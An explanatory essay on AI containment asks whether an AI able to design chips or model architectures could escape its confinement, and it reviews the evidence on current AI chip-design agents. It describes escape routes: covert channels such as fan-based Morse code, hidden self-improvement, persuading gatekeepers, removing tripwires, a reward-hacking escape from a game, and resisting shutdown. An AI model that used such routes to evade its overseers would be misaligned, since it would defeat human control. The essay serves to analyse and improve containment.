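# Could an AI that designs new hardware or architectures escape its containment?

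## What does it mean to contain an AI, and when is control lost?

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, is the practice of limiting what an AI can reach or affect, whatever it is trying to do. For instance, a developer might run a new model on a machine with no internet connection, or let it read files but not change them. Containment differs from alignment, which is the attempt to give an AI good goals. It is meant for situations where alignment has failed, or where nobody yet knows whether it has worked.

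Any such measure assumes that the AI runs on certain machines, at a certain speed, with an internal structure its developers chose. An AI that could design better computer chips, or better kinds of AI model, might make those assumptions false, and some researchers argue that this would make it much harder to contain. Judging their argument requires a few concepts, the oldest of which dates from 1973 and came from work unrelated to AI.

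### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives private data to a "service", a program written by someone else, could stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, whereas wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a complaint.

Lampson listed three kinds of channel through which a service could leak data. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can also carry a hidden message. His example is the bill, which the service's owner has to see and which could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program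 on the same machine can decode the resulting changes in speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but with the right encoding it can carry a message reliably as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

Lampson judged total isolation, which forbids a program all contact with anything else, "quite impractical", because a program depends on the operating system even to read a disk or get processor time, and those interactions can leak information too. He proposed rules instead. Any program that the confined one calls must be either trustworthy or confined itself. The customer, rather than the service, must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. Since enforcement can use a lot of resources, he also allowed a less demanding option, which is to tolerate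 a leak but cap its rate. Lampson thought the problem could be solved, but his rules work only on channels that somebody has thought of, and he conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

That concession looks more worrying when the confined program may be cleverer than the people listing the channels. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy applies Lampson's rules to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. As an example of a covert channel, he describes an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He doubts that anyone could confine such an AI securely for long, and hopes only that good procedures would give researchers some time.

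Lampson's problem fits AI imperfectly. It involves a service that leaks data to a human accomplice, but an AI may have no accomplice, and the trouble may be what it does rather than what it reveals. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) therefore defines containment more broadly, as preventing the AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping its testers' observations of it trustworthy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks.) Under this definition, a container that leaks nothing still fails if it lets the AI rewrite its own log files.

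They give a scenario in which an AI escapes without malice. The AI is trained only to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in such games that let them run their own code, and the AI could use such bugs to set its score to the largest number the score field will hold, 2<sup>31</sup> − 1. If the software around the game then copies the score into a wider field, a higher score becomes possible, which gives the AI a reason to look for a bug in that software too. Each break-out brings an enormous reward, and after the second the AI is running code on a real server.

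### Bostrom's four methods of capability control

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom distinguished "motivation selection", which shapes an AI's goals, from "capability control", which limits what the AI can do. John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes four methods of capability control.

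Boxing restricts the channels through which an AI takes in information and acts on the world. A physical box could be a sealed container with no robotic arms, perhaps inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, since an AI might generate radio signals by moving electrons around in its processor. A box can also limit the information that passes in and out. At the extreme, the AI's only output would be "yes" or "no" answers to questions over a text terminal. Bostrom worries that somebody would still have to sit at the terminal, and that person could be manipulated.

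Incentive methods make it in the AI's interest to cooperate. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the AI's only final goal is to receive reward tokens, secret strings of numbers that its overseers hand out one at a time and can destroy. The first token brings 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, and the second brings 99% of what remains, so two tokens give it 99.99%. It then has almost nothing to gain from long-term plots. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1%, the AI cooperates. The weak point is again the human overseers, because an AI that doubts they will keep handing out tokens has a reason to take precautions against them.

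*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), a paper on the theoretical limits of containment, describes stunting as handicapping the AI with inferior hardware or data. Bostrom saw a dilemma in this method, because an AI with too light a handicap may overcome it, while one with too heavy a handicap is just another dumb piece of software.

Tripwires shut the project down when they detect a warning sign. This can be a behaviour, such as an attempt to send a radio signal, or an ability, such as a skill that improves suspiciously fast. It can also be a change in the AI's internal processing, for example in how it represents its final goals.

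Stunting is the containment method most vulnerable to an AI that can design hardware or software. Slow chips limit an AI only as long as they keep its thinking slow, and an AI that finds a more efficient algorithm gets more out of the same chips without anyone changing the machine. A better chip design is a less immediate risk because somebody has to manufacture and install the chip, though the owners may be keen to do so. Boxing is less directly affected because a faster program is still confined, even if it has become better at looking for gaps. Ability tripwires should catch a stunted AI that is outgrowing its limits, provided that the tests measure the right skill and the developers do not lose patience with repeated shutdowns, which Bostrom thought they might.

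The discussion in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, describes the stunting dilemma in terms of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI, software or hardware that then speeds up further improvement. Developers have to handicap the AI enough that it can't improve itself out of their control, but not so much that it stops being useful. Babcock and colleagues reached a similar view when they graded containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, while heavy containment, such as letting the AI answer only multiple-choice questions, severely hampers the work. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for an AGI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself, though they had no such system to test this judgement on.

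Brian Clegg, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted by the reading group, thought that Bostrom had neglected the basic option of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Babcock and colleagues accept that operators can easily interrupt current software by cutting the power, but argue that an AI that understands its situation can look for ways around the off-switch before anyone tries to use it. The disagreement is partly about whether the AI would act first and whether operators would know they needed to shut it down.

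### Physical, digital and cognitive containment

Containment can be physical, digital or cognitive, and an AI that designs hardware does not threaten all three equally. Physical containment limits an AI through its physical surroundings, including the machines, power, wiring, walls and factories it can use. Bostrom's Faraday cage is an example. Digital containment limits an AI through software and networks. For example, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, keeps a program away from most of the real hardware, although in 2016 people were still finding flaws in leading products that let programs break through to the host. Cognitive containment limits what an AI knows, aims at or can think unobserved, and how much it can influence its overseers' minds. An AI that has data only on peptide chemistry is under cognitive containment, though Bostrom doubted that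 this would hold, because a narrow body of facts can imply a good deal about the world outside it.

This threefold division is not standard. Older texts mostly divide containment, as Bostrom does, into physical and informational kinds, and the informational kind includes measures that work quite differently. Cutting an AI off from the internet limits its network access, while restricting it to "yes" and "no" mainly protects the person who reads the answers.

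The word "cognitive" also has two senses. It can refer to the AI's own thinking, including what it can learn and whether anyone can follow its reasoning, or to the overseers' thinking and whether the AI can talk them into something. Overseers who can inspect all of an AI's reasoning might still be persuaded to release it, and limiting an AI to one-word answers might still leave them unable to see how it reasons. The usual evidence for the persuasion risk is a role-playing experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Playing the AI, he convinced people playing its gatekeeper to let him out, although they stood to gain money by refusing, and others later replicated the result. Role-play between people is weak evidence about machines, but Babcock and colleagues drew a practical rule from it. Past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should have no two-way conversations,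 and past a higher level, even its log files need careful handling.

Real proposals tend to combine digital and physical containment. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, describes a design called Guillotine by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. Its digital containment is a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Its physical containment includes an air gap (no network connection to the outside), enforcement built into the hardware, and fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants. The design uses several layers because each has known weaknesses. For example, an air gap does not ensure that log files are accurate, and developers sometimes make unplanned connections across it to get round a technical problem.

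### Escape and loss of control

An AI escapes when it acts or runs outside the boundary set for it. People lose control of an AI when they can no longer adequately constrain, correct or stop it. Either can happen without the other.

Escape and loss of control can each happen without the other. An AI might break out of its sandbox, an isolated software environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, and reach the server that hosts it. If an alarm goes off and staff cut the power and wipe the machine, the AI has escaped, but the staff have kept control throughout. The escapes from test environments in 2026 were broadly of this kind. Operators could lose control without an escape if an AI ran a country's electricity grid, with full permission and without ever leaving its own servers, for so long that nobody remained who could balance supply and demand by hand. They could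 then no longer switch it off without blacking out the country.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it, so their definition allows for cases like the grid. An AI far short of superintelligence can cause such a loss through disruption alone. They also argue that people hold control at different levels, so losing it over one product or service need not mean losing it over anything more important.

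Most definitions are narrower and concern control of the AI itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, describes loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is stricter and requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) is much looser and counts even a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules as technically a loss-of-control event. Loss of control is therefore commonplace under the loosest definition but has not yet happened under the strictest. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, found no common definition that people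 could act on and proposed three degrees instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Some scale of this kind seems unavoidable, because a claim that an AI "got out of control" means little without details of how far it got and whether anyone could regain control.

### Capability and propensity

Whether an AI could escape depends on its capability, and whether it would try depends on its propensity, or what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats the two as separately measurable. In a standard model of capability, success at a task becomes more likely as ability rises above the task's difficulty, and more ability never reduces the chance of success. But a task can require some of a propensity, such as risk aversion, without requiring too much. The paper's model therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound for the propensity and predicts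 the best results from systems that fall between them. In the paper's tests, the performance of systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed in predictable ways. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

Good containment should hold whatever the AI's propensities are, so a container should be judged against what the AI inside it can do. The risk of an actual escape depends on the AI's capabilities, propensities and opportunities. Babcock and colleagues argued that an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to take over the test environment, because that would help with almost any goal. They based this on reasoning rather than observation, and noted that it means a test to reveal whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

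### Chips, weights and architectures

An AI that "designs new hardware or architectures" could be designing chips or the architectures of AI models, which are very different tasks. A chip is a piece of silicon whose circuits carry out calculations. A model's architecture is the way its parts are arranged and information flows through them; most current models use one called the transformer. The model's weights are numbers that each set the strength of a connection between two parts. To run a model, a computer loads the weights, and its chips perform the calculations that the architecture specifies.

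Chips and model architectures differ in how much work remains after they are designed. Engineers design a chip on computers, but after tape-out, when the finished design goes to a factory, people and machines still have to manufacture it, and then somebody has to install, power and cool it. Writing the code for an architecture more or less makes it, but an architecture does nothing useful without weights. Weights are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly in response to the model's mistakes, so nobody designs them one by one. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are a file, which anyone with access can copy to another suitable computer.

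An AI that designs a better chip still needs a factory to make it, whereas an AI that designs a better architecture may already have access to some of the compute, or processing power, needed to train and run it.

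## Why might an AI that designs hardware or architectures be harder to contain?

The argument that design ability makes an AI harder to contain began as a claim about how fast technology would advance, and no one applied it to containment in detail until decades later.

### The argument from Good to Babcock

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early account of a machine designing its successor in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". Good expected this to lead to an explosive development in science, and guessed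 that it would happen in 1978.

A well-known argument that machines could design better machines is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The paper mentions control only as a condition when it says that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

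In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) quoted that passage and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He also replied to Eric Drexler's argument that people could safely use superhuman machines by physically confining them or building rules into them. Vinge imagined a person locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, whose captors think a million times more slowly. Each hour for the captors gives the prisoner the equivalent of about 114 years to think. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

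The prisoner in this story designs nothing and has an ordinary human mind whose only advantage is speed, which better chips can provide. Vinge thought speed was the lesser danger. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, but he thought the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. For AI, this suggests that a new model architecture could matter more than a faster chip, and that the two together could matter more than either. The story also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, that the captors act on the advice, and that time to think makes up for a shortage of information.

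In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a much stricter form of containment, which he called a "leakproof" singularity. People would create AI inside a simulated world that nothing could leave. Chalmers concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be useful to them, and even watching it lets information out. People would also have to stop information from getting in, since an AI that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade them to release it. Even quirks in the simulated world might reveal something about its designers.

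Chalmers was more hopeful about containing early AIs, partly because a simulation can limit their ability to redesign themselves. An AI that improves itself inside a simulation still can't run faster than the computer outside allows. If its processing happens separately from the simulated world, it may never find its "brain", let alone redesign it. But an AI kept so ignorant of the real world could hardly design chips for it. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) tried to formalise Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure protocol.

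In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) considered how each of the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom's 2014 book says an AI might have would affect containment. An AI good at strategy and hacking might plan an escape through security flaws. One that was also good at technology research might find side channels (unintended physical signals, such as changes in power use) that its guards did not expect. They thought tripwires would probably be ineffective against an AI with full control over its hardware, because it might remove them, so they recommended security boundaries within the system to keep the AI away from its tripwires. They saw containment as a way to test AIs while developing something more robust, and did not expect it to work indefinitely.

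### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the whole argument out step by step. Put together from their work, it runs as follows:

1. The AI can design something better than its designers can, such as a chip, an algorithm or a model architecture.
2. Somebody builds or runs the design, or the AI does so itself.
3. The result falls outside what the containment assumed.
4. The AI has reason to use this against its overseers.
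5. Nobody notices in time.

Only the claim about design skill is purely about capability, and it doesn't require an AI that is superhuman at everything. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) takes from Bostrom the idea of a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but has a talent for coding and AI research. How close current AI comes to this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between chips and software.

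Whether anyone builds the design depends largely on people, money and access to equipment, but competition gives them a reason to build it. Vinge thought rules strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. A company offered a design for a much faster chip would face similar pressure to build and use it, whether or not anyone had checked how the chip affected the company's containment of the AI.

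Whether a new design falls outside what the containment assumed depends as much on the container as on the AI. Some barriers, such as the absence of a network cable, assume very little and don't depend on how fast the AI thinks. Human engineers can also make a container obsolete. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) warns that a universal containment system might cost billions of dollars and then become useless at once as new forms of AI appear, but it does not say that an AI must invent them. An AI designer would make this problem worse if it produced new designs faster than people could revise the container, or if it knew what the container depended on.

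An AI could escape without any motive to act against its overseers, as shown by the example of the AI that hacks its way out of *Super Mario Brothers* for a higher score. Similarly, a hypothetical AI told to make a chip faster might leave out a circuit that enforces security checks because the circuit slows the chip down. A hostile motive would be more alarming because the AI would look for gaps on purpose and keep looking after the first one was closed.

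The last premise is about oversight, but it also depends on the AI's skill at hiding what it is doing. Turchin thinks concealment would be harder than people might expect for an AI that is not yet superintelligent. The AI would need a method of self-improvement that it is clever enough to invent and that outsiders can't see. For instance, if it built a model of itself to experiment on, its use of computing power would more than double, and its overseers could measure the increase.

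### Three routes

A design could violate the assumptions behind an AI's containment in at least three ways, which require different defences.

An AI that designs architectures could get more ability from the same compute. Suppose a developer has judged a sandbox adequate for an AI that can try a thousand ideas a day on its rack of chips. If the AI finds an algorithm that needs half as many calculations, it can try two thousand, with no new hardware and no change in power use. Turchin describes an even less visible case, in which an AI quickly gains ability by discovering a better rule of behaviour or a better way to analyse data, without changing its source code. A tripwire that detects edits to the code would miss this, though one that detects gains in ability might not.

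New hardware might also have properties that the containment did not allow for. A faster chip would bring the AI closer to the position of Vinge's prisoner. The chip might also send signals in an unforeseen way, or lack a protection that the rest of the system relies on. Designs such as Guillotine, which build part of their enforcement into the hardware, would be especially vulnerable if the contained AI helped design that hardware. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI could make ordinary components act as radios, but they thought such attacks might be unlikely and worried more about known kinds of software flaw.

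Hardware can also strengthen containment. Babcock and colleagues hoped that new chip architectures would include better defences against some kinds of attack, and an AI could help design them. Whether its designs improve containment depends on who sets the requirements and who checks the result.

The remaining route is for an AI to design successors that people understand less well than the original. This can disable some safeguards but not others. Babcock and colleagues distinguish "semantic" tripwires, which detect thoughts in an AI, such as a plan to deceive its developers, from "technical" ones, which detect events such as an AI modifying itself. Semantic tripwires require detailed knowledge of the AI's algorithms and data structures, so people may have to redesign them for a successor with a new architecture. A technical tripwire that detects code running in the wrong place might still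 work.

An AI that designs a more powerful successor may be unable to guarantee that the successor is safe. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes a thought experiment about an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It has to design a more powerful AI, Deep Thought 2.0, that will also behave well. The natural way to do this would be to prove that 2.0's reasoning is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. But 2.0 can prove everything that 1.0 can, so 1.0 would also be proving that its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general do that.

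The theorem has limited practical effect. It rules out one kind of proof, but developers can still test systems, and they already lack safety proofs for the large neural networks they build themselves. Losing the benefit of past experience would matter more, because people may learn little about a new architecture from years of testing the previous one.

Haider also reports a problem with "utility indifference", a proposal to design an AI so that it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Such an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it would also have no reason to make even a small sacrifice to keep its successors easy to shut down. The off-switch could disappear over several generations through neglect.

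### The instrumental-goals argument

The usual argument is that an AI would want to escape because escaping would help it achieve its other goals. An AI that makes plans to achieve almost any goal is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, becomes more capable and obtains more resources. These are instrumental goals, meaning that they are useful as steps towards something else. Containment limits all of them, so the AI has a reason to get round it whatever its final goal. Stephen Omohundro, who called these subgoals "basic AI drives", used the example of an AI that only wants to play chess well. As Barrett and Baum describe it, the AI might hoard the world's resources to play a better game.

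If the argument is right, it applies especially to an AI that designs hardware or architectures. Babcock and colleagues say these drives could motivate an AI to build new hardware or software for itself, copy itself to other computers, and avoid attention until it is confident that people can no longer control it. The subgoal of self-improvement would then give the AI a reason both to design something better and to conceal it.

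Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace itself. An AI with its own goals would face a version of its developers' problem, because its successor might have different goals. Good suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The instrumental-goals argument is therefore a stronger reason to worry that an AI will get more out of its own compute than that it will design successors, unless it can be confident that they will share its goals.

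The main objection is that the argument assumes an idealised agent and may not describe the AIs that people actually build. It requires an AI that pursues its goal over a long period, cares about little else and treats restrictions as obstacles. Being good at chip design doesn't imply any of these traits. An AI might care only about finishing its current task, or might be strongly averse to exceeding its permissions. Such an AI might find more compute useful and still not break a rule to get it.

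Haider describes a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI may ignore a shutdown command if its reward function (the formula that scores its actions) doesn't give it enough reason to comply. The simulation shows how a mistake in specifying goals can lead an AI to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that nearly any goal would.

Some writers go further than this objection and suggest that sufficiently intelligent AIs would become cooperative of their own accord. Bostrom and Omohundro, among others, reject this much bolder claim. Under the weaker objection, an AI could still be dangerous, depending on what it is like. Babcock and colleagues similarly start from the drives thesis but allow that it may be false, in which case they think it still serves as an upper bound on how hard containment could be. Using an upper bound is a sensible way to design a container, but it is a poor way to estimate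 how often AIs will try to escape.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum set out the conditions for a catastrophe in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse systems such as nuclear power plants. The outcome to avoid goes at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, joined by "and" where all of them must happen and by "or" where one is enough.

The top event in their tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which requires all six of the conditions below it. Three concern capability: it must be possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by recursive self-improvement, people must create a "seed AI" that can start the process, and containment must fail. The other three concern goals: people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them. They did not assign a probability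 to any of the conditions.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" broadly, to cover anything that stops an AI from gaining enough of an advantage to dominate the world. They divide it into limits on takeoff, the process by which an AI improves itself into a superintelligence, and containment of the superintelligence once it exists. Limits on takeoff can fail in three ways:

- **Hardware quantity:** the AI gets more machines.
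- **Hardware quality:** the AI develops faster machines.
- **Software quality:** the AI develops smarter software.

Each of these can happen in a "hard" takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or a "soft" one, which is slow enough for them to. Containment of the finished superintelligence fails if nobody tries to contain it or if it escapes.

An AI could overcome the limit on software quality by designing better algorithms, and the limit on hardware quality by designing better chips. It could also get hold of more machines without designing anything, so preventing AIs from doing design work would not be enough to prevent a takeoff. The tree does not separately include a chip that leaks signals or a successor that nobody understands, which would matter mainly on the other branch, where the superintelligence escapes.

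Barrett and Baum suggest that a slow takeoff through better hardware may be easier to contain than one through better software, because people could control the AI's access to production equipment. They had in mind people with enhanced abilities, such as those using brain–computer interfaces, but people without enhancements can also control access to a factory.

They join the two branches inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails, but then restate this as the AI taking off *and* the resulting superintelligence not being contained. If each had an independent 0.1 chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 0.19 under the "or" version and only 0.01 under the "and" version. The "and" version fits their definition better, since a superintelligence that never exists can't escape, and one that stays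 contained gains no advantage. On that reading, the two kinds of containment back each other up, which is reassuring only if they don't tend to fail together.

### Is design ability a common cause of failure?

Turchin's estimate for a container with many layers depends heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently. He listed about 30 containment measures and supposed that each had a 0.9 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 30 fail would be 0.9^30, or about 0.042, so measures that rarely work alone would together stop the AI about 96% of the time. Turchin did not think this would hold a superintelligence, and he expected any container to fail eventually if people used it for long enough.

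A smaller example makes the problem clearer. The numbers are purely illustrative. Three barriers each have a 0.1 chance of failing, and if they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now add a 0.05 chance of a single cause that defeats all three at once. The AI gets out if that cause occurs, or if it doesn't and the barriers all fail anyway:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

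This is about 51 times higher than before. A fourth barrier of the same kind would lower the figure only to about 0.050, whereas halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to about 0.026.

Whether design ability could defeat every barrier at once depends on what the barriers have in common. Suppose they are slow chips, a sandbox and a person who reads the AI's reasoning. A more efficient algorithm undermines the slow chips directly but the sandbox only indirectly, and it makes the reasoning harder to follow only if it also changes how the AI reasons. Design ability is then better described as weakening every barrier than as defeating them all. If there were a 0.05 chance that the AI acquired an ability that raised each barrier's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5, and the failures were otherwise independent, the overall chance of escape would be about 0.007. That is seven times the 0.001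 chance without the ability, which is bad, but far less than the 51-fold increase if the ability defeated every barrier.

A single failure that disables every barrier is most plausible when all the barriers rely on something the AI designed. For example, if the sandbox, the monitoring software and the off-switch all run on a chip that the AI designed, one hidden flaw in the chip could disable all of them. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining dissimilar barriers so that a bug in one doesn't compromise the rest. When the AI is a designer, at least one barrier, such as a power switch on a separate circuit, would also need to be designed without the AI and not rely on anything it designed.

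## How well can AI design computer chips?

The argument's first premise is that an AI can design something better than its designers can. Chips are a demanding test of this. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that bringing a leading chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months.

A chip design team first writes a specification of what the chip has to do. It then describes the circuits in code, checks the code (verification), turns it into a layout of components and wires, and sends the layout to a factory for fabrication (tape-out). ChipAgents, which sells AI tools for chip design, estimates that verification takes about 60% of engineering time and writing the circuit code about 25% (cited in *RSI 的新闭环*, 2026, an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu). Both stages consist largely of writing and debugging code, so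 an AI that programs well can in principle take over much of the work.

### Specification

A specification defines what a chip must do and limits its power use, size and cost. It often also sets the architecture, meaning the chip's main parts and how they share the work.

People still do most of the work of specifying chips. For example, two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, a chip for running AI models in low-power devices such as robots and drones. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced in August 2026 that its AI system had then generated the chip's circuit code, tests and software in under two weeks. The company says the system can usually regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

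Redwood runs real language models, but nobody has manufactured it. It exists on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a general-purpose chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, which lets engineers try out a design without a factory. Architect Labs says Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. That claim compares a measurement of the Jetson with a projection, calibrated on the FPGA, of how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". R&D World, a trade publication, pointed out that Nvidia had announced a faster successor to the Jetson that same week, so a manufactured Redwood would face a stronger rival.

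Architect Labs gave its AI more freedom with Frostbite, a processor it described in November 2026. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs that the chip should run well and let the AI agents use ten of them to tune their designs. With no existing design to start from, the agents read research papers, built simple models of several candidates and settled on an idea from 1990 called interaction nets, which treats a program as a web of connected nodes and runs it by repeatedly rewriting pairs of them. The rewrites don't interfere with each other, so the chip can do many at once. The agents also added a feature nobody had asked for, in which idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbours and power down if there is none to take.

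They first wrote a 141-page specification, which the human team deleted after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

On average, Frostbite was 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional processor core. It was 6.02 times as efficient on the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 that the agents had not seen, so the lower figure is the better guide to how it would do on new work. Even that figure needs some caution, because the conventional core is a simple one that the company won't name, all the power figures come from models, and Frostbite can't run existing software. The result is still more relevant to the premise than Redwood, because the agents chose the chip architecture themselves and people decided only what counted as good.

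### Circuit description

Engineers describe circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which states what a circuit computes and stores at each clock tick. AI agents can now write all of this code for a small chip.

Design Conductor, an agent built by the startup Verkor, took twelve hours to produce a complete processor layout from a 219-word document. The document asked for a simple processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The processor's projected clock speed was 1.48 GHz, a little below the 1.6 GHz target, and Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to a 2011 Intel Celeron. The agent could check its processor, instruction by instruction, against an existing simulator that gives the right answers, an advantage that designers of a new kind of chip lack.

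The models behind Design Conductor made mistakes that an experienced engineer would not. RTL describes circuits that all operate at the same time, but the models sometimes treated it like ordinary software that runs line by line. One model concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a faster circuit. The agent corrected such errors after it saw timing reports, but this took extra work. It also needed a very precise specification. When the specification did not limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Verkor's team therefore thought that experienced human architects would remain critical.

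Two months later the team had a much stronger system, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). It used newer models and could write its own detailed specifications. The team asked it to design hardware to run TurboQuant, a method Google had announced in March 2026 for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory. They knew of no existing hardware design for TurboQuant. In 80 hours the system designed an accelerator (a chip, or part of one, specialised for one kind of calculation) with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA, finding and fixing a serious error in one of its own circuits along the way.

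However, Verkor had few simulation servers, so the agent tested the whole system on only 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of context, while real use can involve tens of thousands. The agent's instructions also excluded error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

Agents design better chips when they can use software that already contains human design knowledge. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave two AI models eleven design tasks. In one version, the models wrote RTL directly. In the other, they wrote C++, used a compiler to translate it into RTL, and refined the result. The designs made with the compiler ran 2.6 times as fast on average. On one task, two short compiler instructions produced a circuit that examined 256 items at once, while the same model writing RTL directly managed 32 at most. The compiler helped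 the weaker model more. On six tasks, the weaker model achieved 40% of the stronger model's speedup when writing RTL and 95% with the compiler. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures may not hold up, but some of the agents' apparent design skill evidently comes from the tools.

### Verification

Fixing a bug in a finished chip may mean manufacturing the chip again. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the masks alone, the templates a factory uses to print the circuits, cost over $30 million for a leading process. Engineers therefore try to find every bug before tape-out, when the design is sent to the factory. The evidence about AI is most detailed, and least favorable, for this bug-finding stage.

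*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could build accelerators for language-model decoders, which generate text one token at a time and store values that they will need for later tokens. The agents, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, made 9,136 attempts, counting those in several side experiments. Each agent could test its design against a reference program that gave the right answers, down to the last bit of every stored value. When an agent submitted a design, the researchers froze it and ran tests that the agent had never seen.

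The main benchmark has two parts. In the first, the agents had to build a working accelerator, either from little more than a description of its connections or by adapting an existing one. In the second, they started from a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more of the chip's logic. The overall score is the product of the success rates in the two parts, so it is lower than either. Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 52% of attempts at the first part, averaged over tasks, and 48% at the second, for an overall score of about 25 out of 100. Sol 5.6 scored 24.5, Astra 6 scored 16.8 and Opus 5.5 scored 16.5.

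The agents succeeded more often when they had an existing accelerator to adapt. On four full-size decoders that they attempted both ways, they succeeded in 408 of 704 attempts when adapting an accelerator and 239 of 704 when building one themselves. In 571 of the 1,536 attempts to speed up a correct design, the agent finished without a correct design. Time limits explain part of this, since a full check of one design takes 162 minutes and an agent working on it had only 12 hours.

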